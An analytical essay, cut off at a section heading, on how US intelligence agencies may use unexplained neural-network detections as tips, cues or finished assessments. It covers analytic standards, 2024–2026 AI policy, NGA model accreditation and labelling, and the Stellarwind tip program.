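# Using unexplained machine detections in intelligence: from tips to finished assessments

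## Tips, cues, finished assessments and the proposed compromise

Intelligence agencies collect more images, signals and records than their staff can examine, so they use software to pick out the small part that deserves attention. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) quotes a director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, who estimated that examining twenty years of the agency's future imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. Much of the software now consists of neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Such a program may produce an unexplained detection, which is a report that something is present, or suspicious, on grounds that the recipient can neither state nor check.

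Agencies have to decide how they may use unexplained machine detections. A commonly proposed compromise would let them use these detections to direct sensors and analysts, but not in judgments that go to decision-makers or in any action against people.

### A possible ship

The clearest example of the practice behind the compromise is at sea. Most large ships must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponder, which broadcasts their identity and position. A ship that does not broadcast is called a "dark" vessel. Its transponder may have failed, it may be out of range of a receiver, or the crew may have switched the transponder off. *xView3-SAR* (2022), a paper presenting a large set of radar images for training detectors, reports that most vessels that fish illegally do not broadcast.

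Radar satellites can search for such ships at night and through cloud. They send down microwaves and record the echo. Calm water reflects the microwaves away from the satellite and appears dark, while a metal hull reflects them back and appears as a bright spot. Starboard Maritime Intelligence's *Satellite dark vessel detection for maritime domain awareness* (2022) describes using Radarsat-2, a Canadian satellite that covers about 225,000 square kilometres at a time. Software picks out the bright spots and compares them with the AIS record. If no broadcasting ship was within a kilometre of a spot, it is a possible dark vessel.

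A bright spot in a radar image reveals little about the vessel. Radar images look unlike ordinary photographs, and a ship's tonnage is hard to infer from them, as *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) points out. An optical satellite can show what kind of vessel it is, but each image covers such a small area that somebody has to know where to point the satellite. One commercial type that Starboard lists takes images measuring 24 by 7 kilometres, and more than 1,300 of these would fit into a single radar scene.

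The radar detection, which gives the location, is a tip: a report that something may deserve a look, passed on before anyone has evaluated it. The instruction that then points the optical satellite at those coordinates is a cue. Maxar, a satellite operator, sells an automated version in which radar finds the coordinates, an optical satellite photographs them, and an analyst works out the vessel's identity and activity before anyone sends a patrol. The method isn't limited to vessels. ESA Φ-lab, a European Space Agency laboratory, has worked on pairing a wide-view satellite with a close-up one in the same way to spot whales.

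Weissman, Ivry and Cohen (2025) define tips and cues mathematically in *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence*. A tip consists of a region, a detection time and a priority score between 0 and 1. The system issues one whenever an anomaly score φ passes a threshold θ. A cue is the imaging task that follows, with its constraints (resolution, viewing angle and sensor type) and a function that gives the value of the image at each moment.

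The system has two kinds of trigger, which differ in how much a person could learn from them. One model predicts where a ship should be from its recent track and raises a tip when the ship turns up too far away. Anyone can understand the reason for that tip. Another model compresses each new image into a list of numbers and raises a tip when the list is too far from the average of earlier images of the same place. An analyst can tell from the score that something has changed, but not what.

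Tips are often wrong, and it can be hard to find out how often. From December 2021, Starboard's scientists monitored the waters of Tuvalu, in the Pacific, and matched most of their roughly 700 detections to known ships. Ships longer than 30 metres were rarely missed in the radar images, but noise in them sometimes looked like a ship. A separate service, which locates ships by the signals of their navigation radars, produced an unexpectedly large number of dark detections. Some may have been yachts, warships or passing aircraft, and the scientists suspected that others were nothing at all. They call every unmatched detection a "possible" dark vessel until a patrol or some other independent source has verified it. Without such checks, nobody can compute a system's precision, which is the share of its flags that are right.

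### The ladder of uses

The same detection can serve many purposes. They fall into six tiers, ranked by how serious a mistake would be, and each tier is a class of permitted uses.

1. Direct a sensor. The radar spot aims a camera. If the sea is empty, the operator has lost a picture.
2. Direct an analyst. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists this among the achievements of Maven, the agency's image-analysis program, which points analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. Blanchard and Taddeo call it flagging. They cite a neural network that searched images of 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for missile sites, as accurately as human analysts (90%) and eighty times faster.
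3. Suggest a hypothesis. The output now puts a proposition on the table, for instance that two ships met to transfer cargo, or that a traveller belongs to a smuggling network. In police and counterterrorism work it becomes a lead: a tip about a person or event given to investigators, who must find their own evidence before acting.
4. Report it as labelled machine output. The detection leaves the agency, with a notice that a machine produced it.
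5. Support a finished assessment. Analysts cite it among the reasons for an evaluated judgment, with sources and confidence stated, that they issue to decision-makers.
6. Act against a person. Officers stop, search, arrest or refuse entry to someone, or a military force attacks.

The compromise allows the bottom three tiers and forbids the top two. People disagree about tier 4. In June 2025 NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, announced a standard border for such products reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), as Breaking Defense reported in *‘No human hands’*. The notice also specifies whether a machine interpreted the image or only distributed the product. Whitworth argued that commanders and the president can then ask further questions. That is reasonable, though readers can learn from such a label only how the product was made, not how likely it is to be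 wrong. Whitworth added that a human may need to double-check products used for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation.

### What a finished assessment must contain

The boundary below tier 5 matters because American agencies hold finished assessments to written standards. Congress required these standards in 2004, after the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The central text is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies. ODNI's companion Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. An unexplained detection causes problems under both directives, in three places.

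Analysts should identify the sources and methods behind a judgment and describe what affects their quality, including accuracy and completeness, age, possible deception by an adversary, technical elements of collection, and the source's access, motivation and bias. Under Directive 206, analysts give each source on which a judgment depends a numbered endnote so that readers can retrieve it. A machine detection can have an endnote too, since the directive counts a data record as a source, but readers can trace the detection only as far as the system's output. Analysts can't see inside an informant's head either, but they can ask how the informant came to know something and what the informant wants. Few of those questions have an obvious counterpart for a neural network. Agencies are supposed to refer new kinds of source to ODNI for guidance. In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard on citing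 public and commercial data, including AI-powered services, according to Federal News Network.

Directive 203 defines seven bands of likelihood for expressing uncertainty. "Very likely", for example, means 80 to 95%. Analysts should also explain the basis of the uncertainty, including what would change it. Their confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind the judgment and on their own understanding of the topic. If a detector gives a ship a score of 0.9, that score is a probability only if about nine in ten past outputs with the same score were right, in conditions like the present ones. An analyst who writes "very likely" without establishing this may appear to comply with the directive but has no basis for the number. The directive's vocabulary gives limited help because it left confidence levels undefined, and the National Intelligence University found that agencies apply them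 inconsistently.

The third difficulty is reasoning. Analysts must keep underlying information apart from assumptions and judgments, weigh alternative explanations, and support each judgment with coherent argument. A detection blurs the line between information and judgment. "Vessel at these coordinates" reads like information, but a person who looked at the same smudge and wrote the same words would be making a judgment. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, gives an example from surveillance. A team reports that a suspect drove through stop lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street. A tool that reports only that the suspect drove "evasively" gives the interpretation and omits the facts behind it. McMahon, a US intelligence analyst writing about generative AI tools, concludes that analysts must be able to explain how a tool reached its results.

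The directives do not ban unexplained detections from finished assessments. Directive 203 does not explicitly address technology in analysis, and agencies apply its standards in ways that suit a product's purpose and timetable. Its standard that analysis should draw on all relevant information available also weighs against the compromise. An analyst who leaves out a known detection because a rule excludes it from finished work is withholding something the reader might want. The compromise is therefore stricter than the directives, which seem to permit an analyst to mention the detection along with a frank account of its weakness.

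### Unexplained to whom

How weak it is depends on why the explanation is missing. Sometimes nobody has one. The philosopher of science Duede (2022) explains in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that anyone can inspect every weight in a neural network, but in general nobody can translate the weights into a rule about ships or earthquakes that a person could follow. The engineers then can't explain a detection any better than the analyst can, and they can only test the system on cases with known answers or look for other evidence.

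In other cases the developer could explain the output but the analyst cannot. Starboard's experience with the navigation-radar service comes close to this. The provider processed the satellite signals and delivered only a finished list of positions, so when the scientists suspected false detections, they had no raw data to check. Someone at the provider might have been able to settle the question. The problem in such cases lies in the agency's contract rather than in machine learning, and the remedy is administrative: documentation, training, access to the data and a phone number to call.

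The explanation may also exist but be secret. An agency that passes on a tip often hides how it got it, to protect the method. Directive 206 allows analysts to omit parts of a citation that would raise the document's classification, provided that an authorised reader can still find the source. Somebody can therefore check the source, though perhaps not the person who has to act on the tip. An investigator who does not know where a tip came from also cannot tell whether a second report that seems to confirm it came from the same place.

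These conditions can combine. A secret program may run on a network that its own builders cannot interpret. In that case, clearing the analyst to know about the program would not explain its output.

### The argument from discovery and justification

For all three, the compromise requires someone to carry out follow-up, meaning whatever checks the rules demand for that use, before an output may move up to a higher tier. Once the optical image shows a trawler with its nets out, the judgment rests on the image rather than the radar detection, so it no longer matters that nobody could explain the detection.

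The best defence of this comes from philosophers of science, who have long separated the "context of discovery", in which someone comes upon an idea, from the "context of justification", in which people test and defend it. The terms go back to Hans Reichenbach's work of 1938, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* explains that his version was more complicated than the one that became standard. In the standard version, a hypothesis may come from a dream, a lucky guess or a faulty instrument, and its origin does not count against it if it passes the tests.

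Duede applies the distinction to neural networks and argues that their opacity matters when people treat an output as a finding in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it. In Duede's view, opacity does no harm when the output only points researchers to a hypothesis that they then justify by other means. Duede uses two cases to support this argument.

In the first, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so some connection probably existed. They then identified the three inputs that most affected the predictions and formulated a conjecture. Counterexamples disproved the original version, but the mathematicians corrected it and proved a theorem. The proof does not refer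 to the network.

The other case concerns where aftershocks strike. The best existing theory scored 0.583 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a network trained on past earthquakes scored 0.85. Geophysicists compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, not previously thought relevant, that accounted for nearly all the variation in them. The revised theory is based on physics and its own success in prediction, so nobody had to find out whether the network represents those quantities internally.

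The parallel with intelligence is close and captures something true about the trawler, but the distinction between discovery and justification has critics. In *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, Arabatzis argues that the two contexts cannot be separated. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) replies directly to Duede that deciding an output is good enough to guide further inquiry already means judging its reliability, and that such judgments draw on track record, theory and validation. The paper's main example is AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, which sometimes predicts neat shapes for parts of a protein that have none. Scientists can still use it because reliability comes from the whole workflow. A component trained to predict errors helps rank the candidate structures and marks the doubtful regions of the top one, and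 the developers tested those markings on proteins outside the training data.

In fairness to Duede, both cases above already involve some of this, since the researchers measured their networks' accuracy before following them. The objection doesn't defeat the compromise, but it makes it more demanding. Choosing which tips to pursue takes at least a little evidence, and calling a tip "discovery" doesn't ensure that anyone will later justify it. *From Hallucination to Reliability* adds that building a trustworthy workflow takes established knowledge of the thing under study, and may be impossible without it. Biologists have a great deal of this knowledge about proteins, but analysts have much less about a covert network that is trying to mislead them. Some philosophers would accept a good track record (error rates measured on cases where the truth later became known) in place of an explanation.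 Intelligence work often can't supply one because, as *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) points out, we rarely know what would have happened had we acted differently.

### Three assumptions

The mathematicians Duede describes risked little if a conjecture was wrong, could test it without relying on the network, and were in no hurry. The compromise assumes that the same three conditions hold.

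A wrong tip usually wastes little. Let p be the precision of the tips, v the value of finding a real dark vessel and c the cost of a look. Following a tip is worthwhile when p × v > c. If a look takes one satellite picture and a real find is worth twenty, a precision above 5% is enough, and the calculation doesn't require an explanation of the detection. A wrong tip can still waste more than the price of a picture, because satellites can take only so many. The scheduler that Weissman and colleagues designed has to choose among competing cues, and a false one can displace a real one. The calculation changes more when the look itself does harm. A patrol boat sent to look carries officers who may board the vessel, and the harm falls partly on the people aboard, whom the agency's accounting leaves out. If each wrong tip does harm h to somebody, the condition becomes p × v > c + (1 − p) × h. If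 h is equivalent to ten pictures, the required precision rises from 5% to about 37%.

The follow-up does not depend on the tip. The purest case of this independence is in mathematics. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that a transparent proof-checker can turn the output of a wholly opaque machine into knowledge. The proof-checker applies the same rules whatever the proof's origin, but a person checking a flag may be influenced by where it came from. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, warns that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative.

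Some invented figures show how much knowing about a tip could affect an analyst's check. Suppose that one tip in ten is right, and that an analyst examining the follow-up image recognises 90% of real ships and wrongly confirms 5% of empty patches. Of 100 tips, the analyst confirms 9 real ships and between 4 and 5 false ones, so a confirmed detection is right two times in three. Now suppose that knowing about the tip makes the analyst see ships more readily, and wrong confirmations rise to 30%. The analyst then confirms the same 9 real ships and 27 false ones. The file still records that a human checked each detection, but a confirmed one is now right only one time in four.

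The equipment can also make checks less independent. A second algorithm run on the same noisy radar image may repeat the first one's mistake. In Weissman and colleagues' system, AI models also interpret the follow-up picture, and their reports can trigger new tips. An output could go through this loop several times and seem increasingly well supported before a person examined it.

A follow-up picture has to be taken soon after the detection, because a moving ship leaves its last known position. Weissman and colleagues model the picture's value as exp(−λt), where t is the time since detection and λ is the rate at which certainty about the position decays. At the slowest rate they plot, 0.3 per hour, the picture loses half its value in about two hours and twenty minutes; at the fastest, 1.0 per hour, it does so in about forty minutes. These curves are illustrative, but any moving target imposes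 some such limit. The American standards also allow for urgency. Directive 203 requires analysis to arrive in time for its readers to act on it. Directive 206 allows an agency in a crisis to issue an assessment without full sourcing and re-issue it, complete, within 30 days, though the reader may have acted by then.

Whether the assumptions hold is a factual question, and the answer can differ between two uses of the same machine. Four questions help answer it for any actual system. First, what was unexplained, and was it unexplained to everyone, to the analyst, or only to those without clearance? Second, which uses did the rules allow? Third, what evidence did someone have to add before the output could serve a higher use, and did that evidence come from anywhere other than the tip? Fourth, what happened to the people who relied on the detection and to the people it pointed at?

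## American rules and practice for machine-made intelligence since 2024

The US government adopted a policy close to the compromise in October 2024 and withdrew it in June 2026. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the policy and accompanied NSM-25, a presidential memorandum on AI. The framework applied to AI in national security systems, which are roughly the government computer systems that handle classified information or serve intelligence and military work. Separate rules covered the government's other AI.

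### The 2024 framework

The framework sorted uses of AI into three classes. It forbade a few, required agencies to take a set of precautions before going ahead with those it called "high impact", and only encouraged the same precautions for the rest.

The framework banned agencies from sending out reports or analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without clearly warning readers. It also presumed that AI was high impact, and so subject to the precautions, when it was the sole means of producing and disseminating finished analysis. An agency that used AI this way therefore also had to test the system, train its operators and arrange human oversight. For simpler reports, such as a list of ships that a detector had found, the warning would usually be enough.

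| Use of a machine output | Rule in the 2024 framework |
|---|---|
| Direct a sensor or an analyst | No specific rule |
| Help classify a person as a threat | High impact if the AI significantly influenced the result |
| Issue a report based only on AI | Forbidden without a warning to readers |
| Issue finished analysis produced only by AI | Forbidden without a warning, and high impact even with one |
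| Issue finished analysis that combines AI with other sources | No specific rule |
| Make the final decision on a person's admission to the country | Forbidden |

The framework differed most from the compromise when analysts combined a detection with other sources. The compromise keeps an unexplained detection out of finished work until someone has checked it, whereas the framework let it in as soon as there was another source. Suppose analysts conclude that a port is loading missiles, based on a detector's output and a ten-year-old report that the port once handled them. The old report adds very little evidence, but it means the analysis no longer rests solely on AI.

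A general definition closed part of this gap by also treating AI as high impact when its output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. AI whose detection led a patrol to board a ship might have qualified. But each agency decided which of its own systems met the definition.

The threshold was lower when the subject was a person. The White House presumed that AI was high impact if it controlled or "significantly influence[d]" the classification of someone as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another threat to national security. The presumption applied only if the classification informed decisions that could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or rights. A system whose flag weighed heavily in the classification would still have needed the precautions even if an analyst had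 plenty of other evidence and agreed with it.

These triggers depended on how far people relied on the AI and on the consequences of a mistake, not on whether anyone could explain the output. The framework treated a report based only on an easily explained tip, such as a ship off its predicted course, the same as one based only on an opaque anomaly score.

There is a reasonable case for leaving explanation out. An official can usually find out whether a person contributed to a report and what the report was for, but there is no agreed test of whether an analyst understands a neural network's output. A rule requiring understanding might only have led people to sign forms saying they understood. A trigger based on consequences also directs effort to where mistakes do the most harm. The sole-reliance condition is weaker, because an agency can avoid it by adding a token human contribution.

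### What "high impact" required

From late April 2025, 180 days after the framework came out, agencies had to complete the precautions before using any high-impact AI, including systems they already had. The first precaution was a written assessment of the system's purpose, its expected benefits, the ways it might fail and the quality of its data. The agency had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

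The agency then had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, obtain an evaluation from reviewers not directly involved in building it. For a ship detector, a realistic test would cover the waters, weather and vessel sizes that its users encounter. A good score on a standard set of images would be weak evidence of how well the detector works on a coast missing from that set.

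The framework required operators to have training in the system's limitations, risks and expected modes of failure, and "a general knowledge of how the AI system functions" in the setting where they used it. This was the closest it came to requiring an explanation, and it covered the system rather than individual outputs. An operator can know that a radar detector tends to flag noise as small ships without knowing why it flagged a given patch of sea. Such knowledge may be more useful than an explanation, because the operator can use it to decide which flags to distrust.

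The requirement for human oversight was looser. Agencies had to ensure "appropriate" human consideration or oversight, make clear who was accountable, and take steps against automation bias. They did not have to give reviewers any evidence beyond the machine's output. A reviewer who saw only a marked image and a score of 0.9 could have met the requirement as worded while adding almost nothing to the assessment.

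The framework gave some people affected by AI a way to object. If an AI system informed an adverse decision about a soldier, a civil servant or someone with a government job offer, the agency had to notify that person, as far as the law allowed, and offer human reconsideration where practicable. The precautions for other high-impact uses did not require this for people such as a traveller whom a system helped classify as a suspected terrorist. The omission is understandable, because a notice could expose an investigation. But people who don't know they were flagged cannot point out a mistake, so the agency loses one of its few ways of learning its error rate.

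An agency's chief AI officer could also waive one or more of the precautions for a particular system for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer had to find, in writing, that the precaution would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate the decision. The department head and the president's national security adviser had to be told within three days, so in an emergency the waiver could take effect before they knew of it. The public was to get a yearly count of waivers granted and still active.

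These waivers covered only the precautions, and no chief AI officer could waive a prohibition. On paper, the warning to readers was therefore a firmer requirement than the testing behind the product.

### Directive 505

The intelligence agencies received their own version in ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also called Intelligence Community Directive 505. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump took office. Under Trump, ODNI kept the directive and made technical amendments to reflect his orders against diversity programmes.

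Directive 505 requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. This rule is much broader than the framework's warning because it covers data of any kind, whether AI produced it alone or only contributed to it, as in the mixed assessment about the missile port. Unlike the warning, the rule lets an agency omit the notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it.

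The exceptions matter most for detections from secret systems. A recipient who lacks clearance for a program can't ask how it works or look at its data, so a notice might be the only clue that a machine made the observation. The agency that runs the program also has the strongest reason to leave the notice out.

Staff must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" AI-derived findings when appropriate. An analyst can reject an unexplained detection by declining to use it, but challenging one is harder. An analyst who cannot see the grounds for a detection cannot show that they are flawed, and has to argue from other evidence about the place or from the system's record in similar cases.

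Other parts of the directive could supply that record. ODNI requires agencies to audit their systems periodically, watch for unexpected shifts in performance, tell users how to give feedback, and enter each model in a registry that other agencies can search. An agency must also give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change to an AI system that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. The notice helps because error rates measured on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

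The directive also requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow Directives 203 and 206, the standards for analysis and sourcing. This makes the people who build and buy the system partly responsible, whereas the older directives leave analysts to deal with whatever output they receive. Agencies must keep outputs traceable to inputs "to the maximum extent practicable". With that trace, an analyst can find and examine the image behind a detection, which may be enough for a ship or an aircraft. Tracing helps less when a flag is drawn from millions of records, because a person can retrieve the inputs and still see nothing in them that explains the flag.

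### The 2026 rescission

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which must include the framework, since the two came out together as companion documents. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems.

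As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published that policy. It may have issued it privately, and the memorandum also ordered a classified annex. Until the government publishes a policy, outsiders cannot tell whether American agencies still have a general rule on analysis made by AI alone.

Under the memorandum, the replacement should be as consistent as is appropriate with M-25-21, OMB's rules for AI outside national security systems. Those rules set minimum practices for a category of high-impact AI, so a similar category could return for intelligence. But they were not written with finished intelligence in mind, and the committee usually deals with network security. Another presidential directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, sets out the committee's structure as part of a scheme of cybersecurity governance. It would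 be unusual for such a body to think of a warning to readers of intelligence reports on its own, although the memorandum does require it to consult the intelligence agencies.

It is uncertain whether Directive 505 is still in force, but the text of NSPM-11 better supports the view that it is. The directive's authority comes from the National Security Act, a 2022 statute and a standing executive order on intelligence, none of which NSPM-11 changes. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to revise their existing policies after the new guidance arrives. This implies that those policies remain in force until then, since an order to revise them would make little sense if the memorandum had already abolished them. The counterargument is that Directive 505 could itself be "associated guidance", because one of its stated aims was to advance NSM-25.

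Even on that reading, part of the directive now refers to documents that are no longer in force. ODNI told agencies to carry out impact assessments consistent with NSM-25 and the framework. It also ordered a common scheme for managing AI risk that had to include at least the framework's restrictions and precautions. An agency's lawyers could argue that Directive 505 adopted those restrictions and precautions, so they still apply, or that its references to them no longer have any effect, and NSPM-11 does not settle the question.

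Directive 505 states the notice to recipients, the right to challenge and the link to analytic standards in its own words, so they do not have this problem. In 2025 an agency had to warn readers if a report was based solely on AI, even when it had operational reasons not to. The requirement that remains in public is the notice in Directive 505, which an agency can omit for operational reasons.

### Reasons and objections

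The administration's main argument was speed. The White House said earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" and had made agencies depend on single vendors, while competitors deployed AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. A fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), added that NSM-25 was outdated and had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates". Neither document lists the warning to readers among the burdens. The complaint has more force against the written assessments and independent evaluations, which take time, than against the warning, which takes little effort and delays nothing.

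The memorandum still includes safeguards. It requires agencies to test their systems and make them reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use. As the memorandum defines them, those four qualities concern how a system performs or how people direct and correct it. A detector could have all four and still give no grounds for anything it flagged, as was also possible under the old policy.

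In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, objected that the earlier framework had named forbidden uses, high-impact uses and minimum practices, while NSPM-11 tells agencies to respect rights but gives them little guidance on how to do so. EPIC also noted that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections extend to non-citizens in the United States. That wording could matter a good deal for machine flags about travellers and migrants.

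Other readers saw less of a break. Two former officials assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon, found more continuity than change, especially in keeping humans accountable, but questioned whether anyone trusts this White House to carry out such a policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, thought the memorandum requires speed and safeguards together, but warned that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Agencies had until 3 October to submit common testing methods for review.

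Reporters and analysts outside government disagreed in much the same way. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, described a sweeping revision of the earlier guardrails on military AI, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of a more cautious administration.

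Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different provisions. Horowitz's case for continuity is sound on testing and the chain of command, but weak on machine-made analysis, because the 2024 framework had two explicit rules on that subject and NSPM-11 has none.

### Accreditation and labels at NGA

NGA began building its own controls before the White House wrote these rules. In August 2024 Whitworth, its director, announced a pilot scheme to accredit the computer vision models that find objects in imagery. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports that Whitworth justified the scheme by saying a mistaken identification might leave the United States or an alliance having to apologise for the consequences.

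NGA (2024) described accreditation as evaluating "the methodology and robustness" of the way a program develops and tests its models. Accreditation therefore assesses the builders' procedures. It gives users a better reason than a high confidence score to trust a detector that nobody can explain. But it can't establish that a particular detection is right, or that the detector will work as well in a place unlike those in the tests.

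Nine months after the scheme's launch, Whitworth announced its first two accredited models (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). Maven used one, and another intelligence organisation had developed the second. NGA had also set criteria for a model card, a short document recording what a model is for and how it performs. Whitworth promised to keep the accreditation process quick and said it should not resemble the "onerous" authorisation that government software needs.

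The same speech shows why NGA wants to approve models rather than individual detections. The agency's systems were producing millions of detections a day. Checking one million of them at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours, or some 350 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. NGA expects that the volume of its data may triple within five to ten years. People cannot check every detection, but an agency could still require a human check of the small share that end up in a report.

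By 2026 NGA was looking to outside companies for models. According to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026), deputy director Brett Markham said the agency lacked the time and expertise to build the most advanced models from scratch. NGA opened an accreditation campaign for computer vision models that ran until 21 July. Buying models this way makes it more likely that a contractor will hold any explanation of their detections, and that the agency will need a contract that lets analysts ask for it.

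Models are accredited before they are used, and their output carries a "machine-generated GEOINT" border, the sort of notice that both the framework and Directive 505 called for. In a conference talk that Breaking Defense reported, Whitworth described products that are "100 percent machine-generated" and said the president was among their readers. Whitworth also suggested that no other American intelligence agency routinely labelled products in this way.

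NGA declined to release the template or the full wording of the notice, so outsiders do not know whether it mentions accreditation or error rates. A spokesperson said that software writes each notice from information included with the product. This lets labelling keep pace with production, but the notice can only be as complete as that information. If someone copies a detection into a slide by hand, the software may have nothing to work from.

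### Whether a label does the work of a bar

A bar on unexplained detections forces someone inside the agency to find other evidence before a product goes out, whereas a label leaves that job to the reader, who usually has less time, no access to the raw image and no knowledge of the detector. Whitworth's answer is that commanders and the president can ask further questions, but this works only if someone is on duty to reply and the decision can wait. Breaking Defense also quoted him in the same talk as saying that targeting, warning and navigation "may" call for a human double-check, which leaves open whether a product can go out before the check is done.

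The label "machine-generated" does not help a reader who cannot ask questions decide how much to discount a report. Suppose NGA sends out equal numbers of reports from two detectors, one that finds large aircraft on runways and is right 98% of the time, and one that finds small boats close to shore and is right 60% of the time (these figures are invented). Readers who know only that a machine made the reports, and that such reports are right about 79% of the time on average, will treat the two alike. If they need 90% confidence before acting, they will ignore the aircraft reports, even though those are reliable enough. If they need 70%, they will act on the boat reports, which are wrong 40% of the time.

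A precision figure printed on the border would solve this problem, provided that someone had measured it in similar conditions. NGA's model cards would be an obvious source. The reader would also benefit from knowing what follow-up had already taken place, because an unconfirmed detection calls for a different response if an analyst has examined the image and could not tell than if no analyst has looked at it.

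Labeling unreviewed detections has two advantages over barring them. A bar gives a busy office a reason to get detections past it in the easiest way, with a quick human glance. As in the earlier example of an analyst swayed by a tip, most of the confirmed detections may then be false, even though the file records a human check of each one. A reader may be better off with a plain statement that no human has reviewed the product than with a stamp implying that someone has. Labels also let readers see relevant detections that an absolute bar would withhold.

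In April 2026, while the 2024 framework was still in force, news came out that the CIA had produced its first machine-written intelligence report. If AI alone had produced and disseminated the report as finished analysis, the agency had to warn readers and take the high-impact precautions. Those requirements might not have applied if an officer had revised the text or added a source, even if the machine had supplied every important judgment.

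Few readers would mistake a marked spot on a satellite image for an analyst's judgment. A machine-written report is easier to mistake for one because it can have endnotes, alternative explanations and the approved words for likelihood, all in the right places. Readers normally take these features as signs that an analyst has weighed the evidence, but in a machine's text they show only that the system has learned the format. A border marking the page as machine-made may not overcome the impression that the text gives.

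Labels also get lost as information passes between agencies. An analyst at another agency may read a machine-generated report, accept it and write that a vessel was in port on Tuesday. Directive 206 calls for an endnote, and Directive 505 for a notice if the detection substantially influenced the new product, but someone has to judge whether it did. If the first agency removed the notice to protect its methods, the second analyst has no notice to pass on. The officer who acts on the analyst's statement may be several offices away from anyone who knows that a machine made the observation.

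## The Stellarwind tips sent to the FBI after 2001

From the autumn of 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, sent the FBI phone numbers and e-mail addresses in the United States that it had connected with terrorism. The FBI agents who investigated them did not know that they came from the NSA or how it had found them. The FBI let its agents use the information to start their own inquiries, but never in court. This arrangement was close to the proposed compromise, and it ran for years on a large scale.

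President George W. Bush authorised the program, code-named Stellarwind, on 4 October 2001. It ran without court orders until the government moved it under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security wiretaps, in stages between 2004 and 2007. The fullest account is a classified review by the internal watchdogs of the Justice and Defense Departments and three intelligence bodies (Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI, 2009). The government released it in 2015 with many passages blacked out.

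### How the NSA made a tip

The NSA collected records of phone calls and e-mails in bulk, which showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said. An analyst began with a "seed", a number or address that the NSA had reason to link to international terrorism. Software then listed everyone in contact with the seed, everyone in contact with those people, and so on for up to three steps. If each phone has exchanged calls with 40 others (an invented figure), three steps can reach about 65,000 phones. In the first months the NSA reported most of the American numbers in direct contact with a seed, and also some that were two or three steps away. It called these tips "tippers". A smaller number of tips came from wiretaps.

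Someone at the NSA could have explained almost any of these tips in a sentence, such as "this number called a number that called a suspect." The tips were unexplained because the program was secret, not because a model was too complex to interpret. Stellarwind therefore provides good evidence about how people handle tips they cannot check and where those tips end up, but much less about what an agency can do when no explanation exists.

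The NSA's internal explanations were also sometimes wrong. The agency kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that software compared with incoming records. It told the court that it had found reasonable grounds to link every number on the list to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department admitted that no one had made that finding for most of the numbers, according to the inspectors general's joint summary. An agent who saw only the resulting tip could not have known this.

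### "For lead purposes only"

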